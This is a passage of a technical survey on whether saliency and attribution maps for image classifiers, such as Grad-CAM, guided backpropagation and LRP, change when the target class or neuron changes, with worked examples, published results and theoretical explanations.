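Studies of this kind differ in how they measure likeness and in which two classes they compare. Both choices can change the verdict.

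### Three ways to compare two maps

Suppose a photo has only four pixels, two on a dog and two on a cat. A method gives them the scores $(3, 1, -2, -4)$ for "boxer" and $(-3, -1, 2, 4)$ for "tiger cat".

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. We rank the $n$ pixels of each map from highest to lowest and call the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks $d_i$. If there are no ties, the correlation is

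$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. In the example, the ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/60 = -1$.

Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the brightest parts. If $T_k(M)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in map $M$, the overlap between the maps for classes $a$ and $b$ is

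$$F = \frac{|T_k(M^a) \cap T_k(M^b)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 2$, the top two pixels are on the dog for "boxer" and on the cat for "tiger cat", so the overlap is 0. Two unrelated maps of $n$ pixels share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ pixels by chance, which is 5% if $k$ is 5% of the pixels.

The L2 distance compares the scores themselves:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(M^a_i - M^b_i\right)^2}.$$

The L2 distance between the two maps here is about 11, which is hard to interpret until both maps are on the same scale. If we divide each map by its own L2 norm, the distance is 0 for identical maps, about 1.4 for unrelated maps and 2 for opposite maps.

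Rank correlation and overlap do not depend on scale. The map for a class absent from the photo might be a hundred times fainter than the map for the dog, but both measures give the same result as for two identical maps if the pixels are ranked in the same order. Heatmap software often hides this difference too, because it stretches each map's colours to the full range.

### The most and least likely classes

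Rebuffi and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photos, one per class, through VGG16. For each photo, at several layers, they drew one map for the highest-scoring class and another for the lowest-scoring class, enlarged both to the size of the photo and computed their rank correlation. In one example, the most likely class was "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and the least likely was "black widow spider". Since the photo contains no spider, they expected the spider map to be uninformative and the correlation to be close to zero.

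Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer, meaning that their maps for the least likely and most likely classes rank the pixels in almost exactly the same order.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation came closest to 0. It differs from the ordinary version only in subtracting the map of an imaginary "not this class" unit and keeping the positive part, so this step must explain the difference in their results. The subtraction failed to separate the classes in the two-pixel network, but in VGG16, which has thousands of hidden units, it removes much of what the two maps have in common.

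Three methods scored below 0: gradient times input, Grad-CAM, and a version of the gradient that sums the signed values of all channels. A negative score means that places ranked high for one class tend to rank low for the other. This can happen in CAM because it uses the same activation maps for both classes and changes only the weights in the sum. If a channel that responds to fur has a weight of 2 for "corgi" and −2 for "spider", it raises the furry positions in the corgi map and lowers them in the spider map. Rebuffi and colleagues describe the sum as a vote and take the negative scores as a sign that the network has learned opposite relationships for the two classes. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the negative values, but the bright area of one map can still fall on the blank area of the other.

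Choosing the least likely class probably moves the correlation further from zero than choosing a class at random would. A CAM map adds up to the class's logit, apart from a constant factor and the bias, so the class with the lowest logit is roughly the one, out of 1,000, whose map has the lowest total. That map is likely to be strongly negative wherever the photo produces strong activations.

For signed maps, the right similarity score between two classes isn't always 0. If fur lowers the model's spider score, an accurate spider map has its lowest values on the dog, so its similarity to the corgi map can be negative. A score of 0 also doesn't prove that the maps are good, because two maps of random noise would score about 0 too. A score near 1 is easier to interpret, because it means the maps for corgi and spider are almost the same.

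Discarding negative evidence doesn't guarantee that maps for different classes will differ. Selective NormGrad keeps only the positive products of gradient and activation, yet its corgi and spider maps were strongly positively correlated. This is probably because, with hundreds of channels, some products are positive at almost every position whichever class is the target, so the norm is large wherever the activations are large.

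### Does the map move to the right object?

A map can change with the class and still highlight the wrong part of the image. The Pointing Game, a test by Zhang and colleagues, counts a hit if the map's highest point falls within 15 pixels of an object of the chosen class.

Rebuffi and colleagues played it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photos with boxes drawn around the objects. In the difficult cases, the object's boxes cover less than a quarter of the photo and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre scores 42.4% on these. The table sets VGG16's results on the difficult cases, with each method at its best layer, beside the results of the class-switch test:

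| Method | Correlation, most and least likely class | Pointing Game accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Below 0 | 74.5% |
| Grad-CAM | Below 0 | 74.0% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Closest to 0 | 67.0% |
| Gradient, signed sum | Below 0 | 57.9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | Close to 1 | 57.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | Close to 1 | 53.0% |

The two methods with correlations near 1 rank lowest, as expected, because a map that is the same for the dog and the cat can normally have its highest point on only one of them. The signed gradient does only slightly better, even though its maps change with the class.

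Absent classes need a different check because the photo has no correct region for the map to highlight. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for a network's five likeliest classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the photo counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation scored 60.30%. The contrastive maps highlighted arbitrary regions for classes that the network had predicted but the photo did not contain. Arbitrary regions also push a rank correlation towards zero, which may partly explain why the contrastive method did so well in the corgi-and-spider comparison.

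Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which class a map is for. They chose PASCAL VOC photos with exactly two labelled categories and drew maps for each category with four methods: the DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, and the product of each with Grad-CAM. The networks were VGG16 and AlexNet. They applied each method to 90 pairs of a photo and a category, which made 360 maps, and each map received nine ratings. The 43 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, decided which of the two categories each map showed.

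| Method | Correct answers, alone | Correct answers, multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% | 60.37% |

With two options, people guessing at random would be right half the time. They did slightly worse with guided backpropagation, though with only 90 pictures the shortfall could be chance. Multiplying by Grad-CAM clearly improved accuracy, by nearly 17 percentage points, but people still chose the wrong category for almost four in ten of the combined pictures.

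The study did not include Grad-CAM maps on their own. Asking participants about them would have made little sense, since a coarse patch of colour has no outline to recognise. The results also depend on the assumption, shared by the Pointing Game, that the evidence for a category lies on the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would mark the water, and participants might well give the wrong answer.

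### The two likeliest classes

People often want to know why a network chose one class over the closest alternative. Maps for two such classes are harder to tell apart than maps for classes as different as a corgi and a spider.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested this case on 1,000 validation photos sampled for each network and dataset, keeping only those that the network classified correctly. For each photo, the researchers drew maps for the two most likely classes and measured the overlap of the top 5% of pixels. A method passes if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows that the median overlap is below 50%.

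They compared six methods that draw maps from the activations of a late layer. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM are among them. Grad-CAM++ changes how Grad-CAM averages the gradients. AblationCAM weights each channel by how far the class score falls when that channel is switched off, and ScoreCAM weights it by the score that the photo gets when the channel's activation map serves as a mask. The sixth is CASE, their own method, which removes the part of the gradient that the class shares with its usual rivals. The results on ImageNet were:

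| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

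Only CASE passes on all four networks, and Grad-CAM fails on three of them. These failures are consistent with Grad-CAM's good results on photos of a dog and a cat. Its map can shift from one object to another when the two classes describe different objects, but still highlight the same region when both classes are possible labels for one object.

The two DenseNet columns come from the same network, with the same photos and predictions, and differ only in the layer used to draw the maps. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolution, where all six methods passed. When they used the normalisation layer that follows it, just before global average pooling, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and AblationCAM failed.

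They attribute this to sparsity. On average, fewer than 20 channels were active at the last convolution, compared with roughly 1,050 at the normalisation layer and several hundred at the layers they used in the other networks. They conclude that DenseNet's last convolution contains a few highly class-specific features, which the normalisation layer blends with many others. They also trained DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with five random seeds, and every method passed each time.

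A simpler explanation for the low count is that the last convolution has few channels to begin with. Each layer in a DenseNet block adds a few channels to those from all earlier layers. The last convolution in DenseNet-201 produces only 32, whereas the normalisation layer handles all 1,920 that the classifier uses. Just under 20 active channels out of 32 is about the same share as 1,050 out of 1,920, so the last convolution may not be especially sparse. Retraining with new seeds can't settle this, because the layer has 32 channels every time.

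A map at DenseNet's last convolution covers only the part of the class score that passes through that layer's 32 channels. A map at the normalisation layer covers all the channels, as does a map at VGG's last convolution. The failures at the normalisation layer are therefore the fairer result for DenseNet, and they match those on ResNet.

### When is overlap an error?

Williamson and colleagues call their threshold of 50% overlap lenient, and it is ten times the overlap that chance would produce. In a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels. If they form a single round patch, its radius is about 28 pixels, and moving the patch by 23 pixels reduces the overlap to 50%. ResNet's last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a shift of one cell is enough to pass. When a method fails on ResNet, the brightest patch therefore probably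 stays in almost the same place for about half of the photos or more.

The pass mark can still make similar results look different. On ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM fails with a p-value of 0.87 and Grad-CAM++ passes with 0.018, but both medians are probably close to 50%, because most other p-values in the comparison are either 1 or below 0.0001. When Williamson and colleagues increased the mask for CASE from 5% to 10% and 15% of the pixels, the overlap rose on every network, so a method that passes at 5% could fail at 15% with the same maps.

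A large overlap between the maps for two classes may be correct. Suppose a dog's face and fur add 9 points to the logits of both "terrier" and "poodle", while the shape of the ears adds 1 point to "terrier" and the curl of the coat adds 1 point to "poodle". Accurate maps for the two logits would both be brightest on the face and fur, so they would overlap almost completely even though the network can tell the breeds apart.

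Williamson and colleagues accept this in principle, writing that maps for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle. But their test applies one threshold to all pairs, and a network's two most likely classes are often similar. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photo of a dog and a cat to make VGG16 more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The second most likely class was "space shuttle", and the Grad-CAM maps for both classes seemed to highlight the background. The similarity between these maps may well be accurate, because both classes are kinds of aircraft.

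Williamson and colleagues' results from removing the marked pixels support this view. On VGG, removing the top 5% of pixels according to LayerCAM lowered the network's confidence by 0.154 on average, the largest drop of the six methods, even though LayerCAM fails the overlap test there. The only two methods that pass, Grad-CAM++ and CASE, produced the smallest drops, 0.102 and 0.132. The difference between CASE and Grad-CAM, which fails, was not significant. Even so, the pixels that matter most to a class can be the ones it shares with its rival.

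Coarse maps may also hide real differences between classes. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values when a 7 by 7 map is enlarged to the size of the photo. They combined activations and gradients from several enlarged copies of each photo to get finer maps. These maps marked the individual knots in photos of chain-link fences and longer stretches of chain in photos of swings. This shows that the evidence for two similar classes can differ at a scale smaller than one cell of a Grad-CAM map, although it doesn't test switching the class on a single photo, because the photos differed too.

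Blank maps can make a method look more class-specific than it is. ScoreCAM passes on ResNet with a p-value below 0.0001, yet in the sample pictures from ResNet its maps are often identical for both classes or missing. A blank map has no meaningful top 5%, so software has to pick pixels arbitrarily, and these will rarely match the other map's. If many of the maps were blank, this could explain why ScoreCAM passed.

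Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, found that the L2 distance between maps for different classes can be misleading. They drew maps of 1,000 ImageNet photos for two randomly chosen classes. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, had a larger average distance than guided backpropagation, which suggested that it was more sensitive to the class. In some photos, however, its two maps were practically identical. In the others, the distance was large because one class had a negative logit and a map that was zero everywhere. They judged the method insensitive to the class despite its score, because it never showed different evidence for the two classes.

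### Why do papers disagree about plain gradients?

All these tests agree on guided backpropagation, but published papers disagree about the plain gradient. Rebuffi and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* as evidence that gradient maps are insensitive to the class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) cites the same paper as evidence that gradient maps are very sensitive to the class.

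Nie and colleagues also picked two logits at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet photos, drew a map for each logit with VGG16 and computed the L2 distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or the DeconvNet, whose maps they explain as partial copies of the photo. It was slightly larger for the DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation, which fits the results of the human study. On VGG19, Deng and colleagues likewise found small distances for guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet, and large ones for gradients, LRP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a photo.

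Part of the disagreement comes from the sign of the gradient. In the four-pixel example, the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were exact opposites. If we take absolute values, as the original saliency map does, both become $(3, 1, 2, 4)$:

| Measure | Signed maps | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −1 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top two pixels | 0 | 1 |
| L2 distance | 11 | 0 |

By every measure, the signed maps differ as much as possible and the absolute maps are identical. Real gradients are less extreme, but a region that raises one class's score and lowers the other's is still bright in both absolute maps. We can therefore infer little about the ordinary saliency map from the negative score that Rebuffi and colleagues report for the signed gradient. They treat the two as separate methods.

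Noise is another likely cause, because gradients vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a dog have the values $(3, -2, 2, -3)$ for one class and $(-2, 3, -3, 2)$ for another. The L2 distance is 10, close to the largest possible for maps with these norms. The average absolute value is 2.5 for both, so someone looking at the whole photo would see the same grey speckle on the same dog. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged their pictures by eye, which favours the overall pattern, whereas the L2 distance includes the change at every pixel.

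A large distance also doesn't prove that the map reflects anything the network has learned about the classes. Nie and colleagues repeated their measurement on an untrained VGG16 with random weights, and gradient maps again had a much larger distance than the other two methods. The untrained network's gradient maps differ between logits because each logit has its own random weights.

Deng and colleagues give an example from a trained network, using a photo of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat. SmoothGrad's maps changed more with the class than guided backpropagation's did, but its map for the cat still marked both animals.

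The Pointing Game is a more practical comparison. On the difficult photos, again with each method at its best layer, the absolute gradient located the correct object 66.4% of the time with VGG16, and the signed sum 57.9%. With ResNet50, the figures were 70.3% and 62.9%. The absolute gradient may do better because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative values from cancelling when the channels are combined.

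## Does a picture made for one neuron describe that neuron?

Researchers also draw attribution maps for hidden neurons to find out what each one responds to. Zeiler and Fergus used the DeconvNet for this, and Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation to visualize neurons in higher layers. Such a picture describes a neuron only if choosing another neuron would change the picture.

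To make their pictures, Zeiler and Fergus ran the ImageNet validation photos through their network and found the nine strongest activations for each channel in a sample. They then projected each activation back to the pixels with the DeconvNet and printed the results beside the matching patches of the photos.

The pictures suggested a hierarchy. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches had little in common, but the projections showed grass. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this channel responds to grass in the background, not to the foreground objects.

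Zeiler and Fergus also checked some of the pictures by occlusion. When a grey square covered the part of the photo that appeared in the picture, the channel's total activity dropped sharply. The picture had therefore marked a region that mattered to the channel. But they tested only the strongest channel in each photo, so other channels might have given the same picture.

### Swapping the neuron

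Mahendran and Vedaldi saw a problem with this procedure. The search for photos already reveals a lot about the neuron. Nine photos full of dog faces suggest a dog-face neuron before anyone runs a backward pass. The backward pass then depends on two things, which they write as

$$\text{picture} = \phi^\dagger(e, r).$$

Here $e$ selects the neuron, and $r$ contains the ReLU masks and pooling switches from the photo. The researcher picked the photo because it excites the neuron, so $r$ also carries information about the neuron, but only indirectly.

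To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photo of a house through AlexNet, kept $r$ fixed and changed $e$. They used three versions of $e$:

- the most active neuron;
- another neuron, chosen at random from those that still gave a picture;
- a random mixture of all neurons, with no negative weights.

They repeated this with the DeconvNet, the plain gradient and a hybrid they call DeSaliNet, which has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. They also compared two depths, pool5 (the last max-pooling layer) and fc8 (the layer of class logits).

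The pictures barely changed, particularly at fc8. The random mixture is the most informative case, because it singles out no neuron yet gives nearly the same picture as the most active neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that these pictures are poor direct descriptions of neurons, especially deep ones.

The conclusion came from judging pictures of a few photos by eye. The class-switch scores support it for guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet, but they are mixed for the plain gradient, so the conclusion is less secure there.

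A pool5 picture covers only a patch of the photo, while an fc8 picture covers all of it. The patch comes from the neuron's receptive field, which depends on the architecture and not on the learned weights or the photo. It is therefore not a sign of selectivity, though it can make the neuron seem selective for one object.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field are connected to the neuron by more paths than pixels near its edge, so the picture fades towards the edge whatever the neuron has learned. Mahendran and Vedaldi confirmed this by giving the backward pass random filters, which still produced a patch of limited extent. When they brightened a pool5 picture, the patch grew, because the outer pixels had been faint rather than blank.

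This doesn't settle whether the grass channel responds to grass. Each of its nine photos has its own masks and switches, so a texture common to the projections is harder to dismiss than a single picture. Projecting a different channel from the same nine photos would show whether the grass disappears. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not run this check on the original network because they could not obtain a copy.

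### What the pictures do capture

If the picture hardly depends on the neuron, most of its content must come from the masks and switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much information these contain by training a second network to reconstruct the photo from the first network's output. They gave the second network the masks, the switches or both as extra input.

Using both switches and masks gave an L2 reconstruction error on validation photos 15% lower than using switches alone and 46% lower than using masks alone. The error with switches alone was 36% lower than with masks alone, so the switches contribute more to the reconstruction than the masks do.

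The order is different for the sharpness of the pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight kinds of backward pass, with and without the switches, the masks and the blocking of negative signals. Blocking negative signals mattered most for clear edges, followed by the masks and then the switches. The object remained recognisable even when the backward pass ignored the switches and put every value at the centre of its pooling window.

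Masks and switches record where filters responded but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives the position of each wave's crests, and the amplitude gives the wave's strength. Replacing the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the image's edges visible. Similarly, using a random mixture of neurons scrambles the strengths in a DeconvNet picture but leaves the positions unchanged.

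The pictures also show which part of the photo is the main object, which is more useful than showing edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photos with hand-drawn outlines of the foreground object. For each photo, they made a picture for the most active class neuron and passed it to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough marking into an outline. They compared this outline with the hand-drawn one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

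| Starting point for GrabCut | IoU, AlexNet | IoU, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| DeSaliNet | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| DeconvNet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The best earlier method scored 57.3%, but it used 60,000 hand-drawn boxes and other annotations. The gradient and DeSaliNet scored close to that using only class labels. The DeconvNet scored barely higher than a fixed blob. It is the only one of the three that does not use the ReLU masks, so the masks seem necessary for separating the object from the background.

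Only 215 of the 445 object categories in this test were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. A picture for the most active class neuron can therefore outline an object that the network has no class for. This helps in finding objects, but it also means that a clean outline of a dog is weak evidence that the chosen neuron is related to dogs.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photo

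Nie and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about untrained networks. Their basic network has one convolutional layer with random filters, a ReLU and a dense layer with random weights. Guided backpropagation in such a network returns approximately the input photo, whichever logit is the target.

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with the values $(1, 0)$ and there are four filters: $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Two hidden units share each filter, one connected to the target with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. The first two filters give a response of 1, so their units are on, while the other two give −1, so theirs are off.

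| Method | Which filters it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Those of all "on" units, with their signs | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | Those of all units with a positive weight | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Those of "on" units with a positive weight | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch at twice its brightness. A filter's unit is on only if the filter points roughly the same way as the patch, so the filters whose units are on add up to something that resembles the patch. The gradient doesn't resemble the patch because positive and negative weights cancel, and the DeconvNet result doesn't because it includes filters that point away from the patch. If we choose a second target whose weights have the opposite signs, each method gives the same result as before.

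The general proof follows the same steps. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the photo, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to target $k$. The guided backpropagation map is

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_j D_j^\top \sum_i \max(V_{ij,k},0)\; w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0],$$

where $D_j^\top$ puts the patch back in its place and $Z_k$ rescales the result.

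1. With many filters, the inner sum is close to the number of filters times its average term.
2. The weights $V$ and the filters are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages.
3. The average of $\max(V_{ij,k}, 0)$ is a positive constant, the same for every target $k$. This is where the target drops out.
4. If the filters' entries are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average "on" filter is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; c\; y_j / \lVert y_j\rVert$, which points in exactly the direction of the patch.
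5. Putting the patches back gives the photo, provided that all patches have about the same norm.

Step 3 fails for the gradient because the average of $V$ itself is zero, and step 4 fails for the DeconvNet because the average over all filters is zero. Nie and colleagues prove that both methods give random noise in this network.

Adding max pooling improves the DeconvNet's pictures. The pooling switches send the signal back only to the unit with the largest value in each window, and that unit was usually active. The switches therefore act roughly like the ReLU mask in guided backpropagation. The imperfect match may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

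The theorem requires a large number of filters, but convolution keeps that number realistic. It grows with patch size, and for filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand is enough for an error below 0.1. A dense layer has to average over the whole photo rather than a patch, so it needs more units. Nie and colleagues found that, on a photo of only 64 by 64 pixels, a dense network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

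Adding layers to a random network changes little. Nie and colleagues argue that the signal reaching the first layer still behaves like independent random numbers with mean zero, so the same steps apply. In an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet both reproduced the photo in fine detail.

Trained networks are harder to analyse because their filters are no longer random. Filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so flat patches activate few units and disappear from the picture. Later layers remove more of the background, leaving a partial copy of the photo.

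To explain why this copy is the same for every target, Nie and colleagues compared the incoming weights of two randomly picked neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer and found that their histograms were nearly identical. They infer that the signals these neurons send back to the pixels are nearly identical too, so a picture for one would match a picture for the other.

This step is weaker than the theorem because it is an approximation, not a proof. Two neurons can have the same histogram and still attach their large weights to different inputs, so the inference works only if each neuron averages over so many inputs that the arrangement of the weights hardly matters. That is plausible for a layer in which every neuron has 25,088 inputs.

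An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports the idea that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet pictures are copies of the input photo. They altered a photo of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet pictures stayed almost the same, as copies would, since the photo had hardly changed.

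### Why the target fades in LRP and excitation backpropagation

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that excitation backpropagation and some versions of LRP lose information about the target neuron in a different way. These methods, like deep Taylor decomposition, pass relevance down only along positive contributions, a rule known as the $z^+$-rule.

Excitation backpropagation is a random walk from the target down to the lower layers, and the position of a random walk tends to depend less on its starting point as the walk gets longer. Suppose each layer has two units, left and right, and at each step the walker stays on the same side with probability 0.75. The table gives the probability that the walker is on the left.

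| Steps | Started on the left | Started on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 49.95% |

The difference halves with every layer. After ten layers, the maps for the two starting units are practically the same.

In matrix form, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ whose entries are all zero or positive. If $v$ is the vector that selects the target in layer $k$, the map is

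$$R = C\,v, \qquad C = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_k^+.$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of factors grows. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors, so

$$C\,v = c\,(\gamma^\top v).$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the map for any target is $c$ multiplied by that number. Changing the target can make the map brighter or fainter, or flip its sign, but it cannot change the map's spatial pattern. Software that rescales the colours also removes the difference in brightness.

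The proof is geometric. The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the same quadrant and form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. With repeated multiplication, the cone narrows until only one direction is left. The ordinary gradient doesn't behave this way because negative entries allow the columns to leave the cone.

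The theorem assumes that the sequence of matrices converges to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Two columns are orthogonal if the corresponding units in the layer above share no inputs, so that their walkers can never meet. This happens in a convolution with 1 by 1 filters, which never moves the walker sideways. The walk then loses information about its starting channel but keeps its position. Larger filters overlap, so positions mix too, though more slowly than in dense layers.

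A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations, products of random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the remaining differences were no larger than rounding errors.

Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in real networks. They replaced the relevance in the final layer with two random vectors, propagated both back through the network and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer, where 1 means the same direction. They used 200 photos, with five random vectors per photo, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In the small network, the median similarity for LRP with the $z^+$-rule was above 0.999999.

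Almost every method that changes the backward rules reached at least 0.99. There were three informative exceptions:

- LRP with its basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, did not converge.
- LRP that subtracts negative contributions with a large enough weight converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. With the most common setting, which counts positive contributions twice and negative ones once, it still converged.
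- DeepLIFT, which compares a photo's activations with those of a reference image, did not converge. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, it converged, as the theorem predicts.

In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each position. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the pattern across channels hardly depends on the target, but the relative brightness of different positions could still change with the target. For the $z^+$-rule, a direct comparison shows that it changes little. LRP maps of one photo for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

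The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the DeconvNet. They apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues cite the image-recovery argument for these methods, although they measured convergence there too.

### Can one theory explain both?

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, attribute all of this to the masks and switches. They point out that the same neurons receive relevance whichever class is the target, because the masks and switches block the same routes each time. Sixt and colleagues disagree, and I think they are right, because gradient times input uses the same masks and switches, yet its maps can differ strongly between classes. The masks determine where a map can be non-zero, but the values there can still change between classes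 unless the backward rule also discards negative signals.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for guided backpropagation, LRP with the $z^+$-rule and deep Taylor decomposition. Each of these rules removes negative terms from the backward signal, which makes the signal more like the layer's own activations. A signal that resembles the activations of one layer then produces an even closer resemblance in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. They measure the result by its alignment with the photo:

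$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Their version of the image-recovery theorem requires only that the filters point in all directions equally often, so the weights don't have to be normally distributed. The step from layer to layer assumes that the weight vectors in a layer have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Random networks nearly satisfy this assumption, but a trained VGG-16 satisfies it less well.

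The experiments fit the theory. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient's rule with one of the others, layer by layer from the top, the alignment rose with each replacement. It rose further when they dropped the target and sent a layer's own activations back to the pixels, so the picture most like the photo was not made for any particular neuron.

They also tested hidden neurons. In each layer of a trained VGG-16, they made one picture from the most active tenth of the neurons and another from the least active tenth of those that were on. The two pictures aligned with the photo to clearly different degrees in the lower layers, but this difference shrank to zero in the higher layers. This agrees with what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw by eye, although the test compares groups of neurons rather than single ones.

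Zheng and colleagues also claim that their theory predicts better than the earlier ones, but the evidence for this is less convincing. When they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, the pictures lost much of their content, whereas the rank-one argument supposedly implies no change. However, removing nearly all connections can create columns of zeros and columns at right angles to each other, and Sixt and colleagues exclude both cases.

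### Better ways to describe a hidden neuron

Activation maximisation avoids the problem by doing without a photo. It starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the activation $a_u$ of the chosen neuron:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial x}(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Most versions also penalise unnatural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons why this method escapes their criticism. Noise contains no object that the masks and switches could copy, and each step computes new masks and switches. Whatever structure appears in the final image must come from the neuron and from the penalty.

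The method generates an image that would excite the neuron, but it cannot show which part of a given photo excited it. Zeiler and Fergus object that it needs a carefully chosen starting point and does not show how far the pattern can vary before the neuron stops responding. Their nine photos per channel give some idea of that variation, even if the projections add little.

To explain a neuron's response to a particular photo, one can subtract what its map has in common with other maps. Gu and colleagues did this for eight active neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer, using a photo of a toyshop. Each neuron's receptive field covers the whole photo, so position alone cannot make their maps differ. Ordinary LRP gave eight nearly identical maps. Gu and colleagues then made a second map for each neuron with the signs of its incoming weights reversed, as in contrastive excitation backpropagation,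 and subtracted it from the first. The resulting maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla, a bird and a panda.

Gu and colleagues checked these maps by covering a 9 by 9 pixel patch at each map's highest point and measuring all eight neurons again. Activation usually fell most in the neuron whose map was used to place the patch. This is better evidence than Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test because it compares neurons on the same photo. However, two of the eight neurons shared a map that highlighted a tiger, and Gu and colleagues found that many other active neurons also shared maps, so the subtraction separates only some neurons.

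Concept relevance propagation starts LRP from a class score but lets relevance pass only through a chosen hidden channel, so the map shows where that channel contributed to that class. It can also select example photos by the channel's contribution instead of its activation. If it uses the $z^+$-rule in the layers below the channel, the maps for two channels can lose their differences in fine detail. They can still differ in position, because the two channels may be active in different places.

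Hand-labelled parts of objects allow a more objective test. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photos with outlines for 18 attributes such as wheels, horns and floppy ears. They used it to check Grad-CAM maps of single neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes:

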